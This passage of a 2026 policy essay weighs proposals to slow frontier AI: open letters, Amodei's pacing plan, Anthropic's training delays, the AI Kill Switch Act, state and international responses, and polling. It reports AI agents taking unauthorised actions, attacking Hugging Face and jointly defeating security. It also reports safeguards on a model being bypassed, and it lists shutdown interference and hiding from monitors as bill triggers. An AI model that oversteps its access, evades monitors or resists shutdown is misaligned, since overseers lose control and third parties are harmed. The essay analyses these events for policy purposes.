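There is some indirect evidence. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes even a coordinated slowdown, which suggests that he would carry on whatever his rivals did. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say they want a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI have each paused some training without waiting for anyone else. In the table, halting alone is a losing move, so these pauses suggest that a short, partial halt harms a leading company less than the race objection implies. They don't show that any company would accept a long halt.

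The table also has only two players. If six companies made a deal and each independently had a 90% chance of keeping it, the chance of all six keeping it would be 53%.

### Letters and statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk signed it in the same month he set up his AI company, xAI.

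Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks that pause would have been a mistake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that nobody could have used the extra time well, because the models of 2023 were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and Amodei's argument has some merit for alignment research. But governments could have used those months to learn to count chips, which didn't depend on how capable the models were.

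The institute's statement of October 2025 had a narrower target and a stricter condition. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, describes it as a call to ban the development of superintelligence until the technology is reliably safe and controllable. The statement also required strong public support before the ban could end, so the ban would be a pause, though it could last for decades. The signatories had little in common politically, which made them hard to dismiss as one faction. However, they did not include the heads of the leading AI companies and offered no plan for enforcement.

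The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) began with 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI research, so that people would have the option later. They did not ask anyone to slow down, which made the request much easier to sign than a call for a pause. Some signatories wanted to go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist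 of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

### Amodei's slowdown and Anthropic's delay

Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June 2026, before any other leading AI company, according to Axios. It disclosed at the same time that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. In September Amodei went further and argued that companies must slow the pace at which they make models more capable.

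He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan had three parts:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI has done so too.
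2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

None of this is a halt to AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also said that pacing doesn't mean stopping. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would back international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

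Amodei's November essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the frontier. The government could block a release, or even training inside a company, if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. To limit self-improvement, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

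#### What Anthropic has done

By then, Anthropic had already paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which its model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

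The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November was different because no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He calls this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

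Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, expect a smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of its length, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic held up one training run while its research continued. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since six weeks may matter a good deal to a company's competitive position but hardly change when dangerous capabilities arrive.

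Waiting periods produce longer delays in the same model. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. If companies kept to such a wait throughout the period of rapid progress, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The forecasts are very uncertain, but the ranking is plausible because a waiting period slows the research itself.

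Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time people need. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks learning to align superintelligence with high confidence would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. His plan treats the race as an assurance game that might turn out to be a prisoner's dilemma, and uses the opening pause to find out which it is.

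### Objections to a slowdown

The objection American politicians raise most is that a slowdown would hand the lead to Chinese developers, whose downloadable models are closing the gap. This is a strong argument against a long halt by the United States alone. It is weaker against a delay shorter than the American lead, and it doesn't apply to a joint halt that both countries can verify. Amodei would protect the lead with stricter export controls on chips and better defences against Chinese companies copying American models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. But denying China chips also gives it less reason to trust an offer to slow down together.

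Opponents also point to the money at stake. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a third of the country's wealth is in those shares. A sudden halt could therefore hurt people who have never used a chatbot, though the cost will probably be larger later if investment keeps growing. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that several fellow Republicans feared regulation would stifle innovation.

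Other critics doubt the motives of people calling for restraint. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) quotes Brian Roemmele, an entrepreneur, who saw Amodei's September essay as a sales pitch for Anthropic's expected share offering. Several technology investors accused the company of regulatory capture, meaning it wanted rules that would keep it on top. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said AI companies' interest in slowing down was not purely altruistic, because they faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

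Anthropic does have these interests, and large companies can usually bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones. However, a company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and limit its liability. Amodei opposes both in his November essay. Even if he is self-interested, he could still be right about the danger.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is producing a race to the bottom, but he doesn't think the leading company should set the pace for everyone. Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all say that rules set by the industry alone would be insufficient, which is consistent with his view. But so far the companies have chosen, measured and ended the delays themselves.

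Finally, a slowdown may be too hard to negotiate. One expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks it could be harder than the Cold War nuclear arms treaties. Those treaties took years of talks between two governments that controlled all the weapons involved, while private companies own most frontier AI.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a narrower measure, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to switch their systems off, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The bill went to committee on introduction and has not become law.

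| Subject | Terms of the bill |
|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that offer a covered system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| Systems covered | AI developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices |
| Exempt | Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use |
| Standing duties | Be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down; report incidents within 15 days |
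| Incidents that allow an emergency order | Interference with a lawful shutdown; unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage; hiding abilities or actions from monitors; loss of control |
| Appeal | The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days; asking for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking an emergency order |

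The Secretary must consider a graduated system, in which a company might slow a model down, disable one of its abilities or move customers to an earlier version before shutting the model down completely. The Secretary must also consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. After an emergency order, the company must preserve the model's weights and records, and officials must verify that it complied. At the largest penalty, a company that only just qualified would lose its whole $500 million in 25 days.

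In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) answers the objection that the government already has enough power by pointing to the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. He argues that officials had to improvise with a trade law that offered no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. This is convincing, and the bill's appeal process is clearer than anything Anthropic had in June. But the bill requires only a report to Congress, not a public explanation, and sets no expiry date for orders.

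*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the June withdrawal and the Hugging Face incident, but as worded, the bill might not have applied to either.

The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Lawyers could argue that a test is no longer structured once the agents are on the open internet, but the bill doesn't define the phrase. The bill also covers companies for systems they make available to others, whereas most of those agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never offered to customers. The Secretary could issue an emergency order on Fable 5 only after deciding that an incident "has occurred". The government complained in June that somebody had found a way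 round the model's safeguards, which is a reason to fear a future incident.

But some of the triggers are very broad. Loss of control includes any case outside testing where a system pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, and agents do that fairly often in small ways. The Secretary's order must be proportionate, but a hostile official could find many grounds for issuing one. Congress could fix both problems by covering internal systems and credible threats, and by setting a minimum level of harm for the vaguer triggers.

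Lieu compares the power to recalls of contaminated food and defective cars. The comparison works for a model that runs on its developer's machines, but not for one whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. The bill also covers running AI but not training it. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a campaign group that supports the bill, said more work was needed on the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

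### California and Britain

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the $100 million threshold in Lieu's bill, especially as training becomes cheaper, although the Secretary would review that definition every year.

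In September 2026, Newsom directed state agencies to draft new AI safety rules and revived the kill switch from the bill he had vetoed, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites inaction by Congress, apparent attempts to use AI to create biological weapons, and AI agents that had worked together to defeat companies' security. On 23 September, Newsom named a group of experts to help carry out the order, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists "advancing creation of a 'kill switch'" among their tasks.

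The order matters more than most state policies would because 32 of the world's 50 leading private AI companies are in California, by the state's count. But a governor's order directs state agencies and can't impose the kind of duty on private companies that the vetoed bill would have created. For now, California plans to develop a kill switch but doesn't require companies to have one.

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch that same month. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the government's main reason was that stopping AI in Britain would not protect the country from superintelligence created in the United States. This is the race objection as made by a country that isn't leading the race. It is a good argument against halting development only in Britain, but a poor one against being able to switch off a dangerous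 system in a British data centre, which would be useful wherever the developer was based.

### The United States, China and the United Nations

Donald Trump's government has the most direct power over the leading AI companies, and it has preferred to persuade them. In September Trump dismissed the executives' warnings as "negative forces". On 29 September the White House announced an accord with technology companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises it as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them.

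The accord includes internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards, and the White House was considering making these binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But a company that broke its promises would face no set penalty, which is the weakness that matters in a prisoner's dilemma. Trump's tone softened in November, when Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported that later that month he told foreign leaders the United States opposed any form of robust regulation.

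The American position on working with China has been inconsistent. Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, and in his November essay Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Yet a few days after the visit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026). A hotline would still be worth having, because it requires much less trust than a treaty and officials in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise repeatedly wanted a prepared way to talk to China.

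The Chinese government is wary of any American attempt to impose a regulatory framework on it, and it encourages developers to release models that anyone can download and modify. It has an obvious reason to suspect a slowdown proposed by the country in the lead, particularly when Amodei's plan would start with democracies and tighten chip controls. This doesn't show that China would refuse a deal on equal terms, which nobody has offered.

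The United Nations has called for more than either government has. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He can't compel them, and the United States and China can each veto any Security Council attempt to enforce such a framework.

### Public opinion

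Voters seem more willing than their governments to restrain AI, but how willing depends on the question. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours AI regulation, in which 86% of American voters supported requiring companies to keep a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful systems. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed. The office gave no sample size, survey dates or exact wording, so the poll is weaker evidence than the 86% figure suggests.

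Pollsters have also asked about slowing or pausing AI development. Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness. YouGov and the research organisation Rethink Priorities each asked about a pause shortly after the 2023 letter, and the Future of Life Institute ran a poll to accompany its 2025 statement.

| Sponsor | Sample and date | Proposal | In favour |
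|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | US voters, number not given; cited July 2026 | Companies must be able to shut powerful AI down | 86% |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| YouGov | 20,810 US adults, April 2023 | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% |
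| Rethink Priorities | About 2,400 US adults, April 2023 | A pause on AI research | 51% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever | 64% |

The 86% figure measures support for a kill switch, not for a pause, let alone a ban. A kill switch leaves AI running until something goes wrong, and many people want one so that development can continue. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs Lieu's bill, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Someone who agrees with him would support the bill and oppose a halt on training.

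Support for a pause is lower and less stable. YouGov and Rethink Priorities polled people on a pause in the same month and got results 18 points apart. YouGov's question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for the pause, which may have encouraged agreement. The Future of Life Institute was campaigning for the position that its own poll found 64% of people held. That 64% combines people who want to wait for proof of safety with people who never want superhuman AI, so it doesn't show how many would support a permanent ban.

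All the surveys in the table about pauses and bans came before the escapes and shutdowns of 2026, which may have increased support. They also asked about support for restraint without naming anything specific that people would have to give up, such as a medical treatment or part of a pension, though Gallup did mention slower progress. None of the questions about a pause or a ban asked whether people would still want one if China refused to join.
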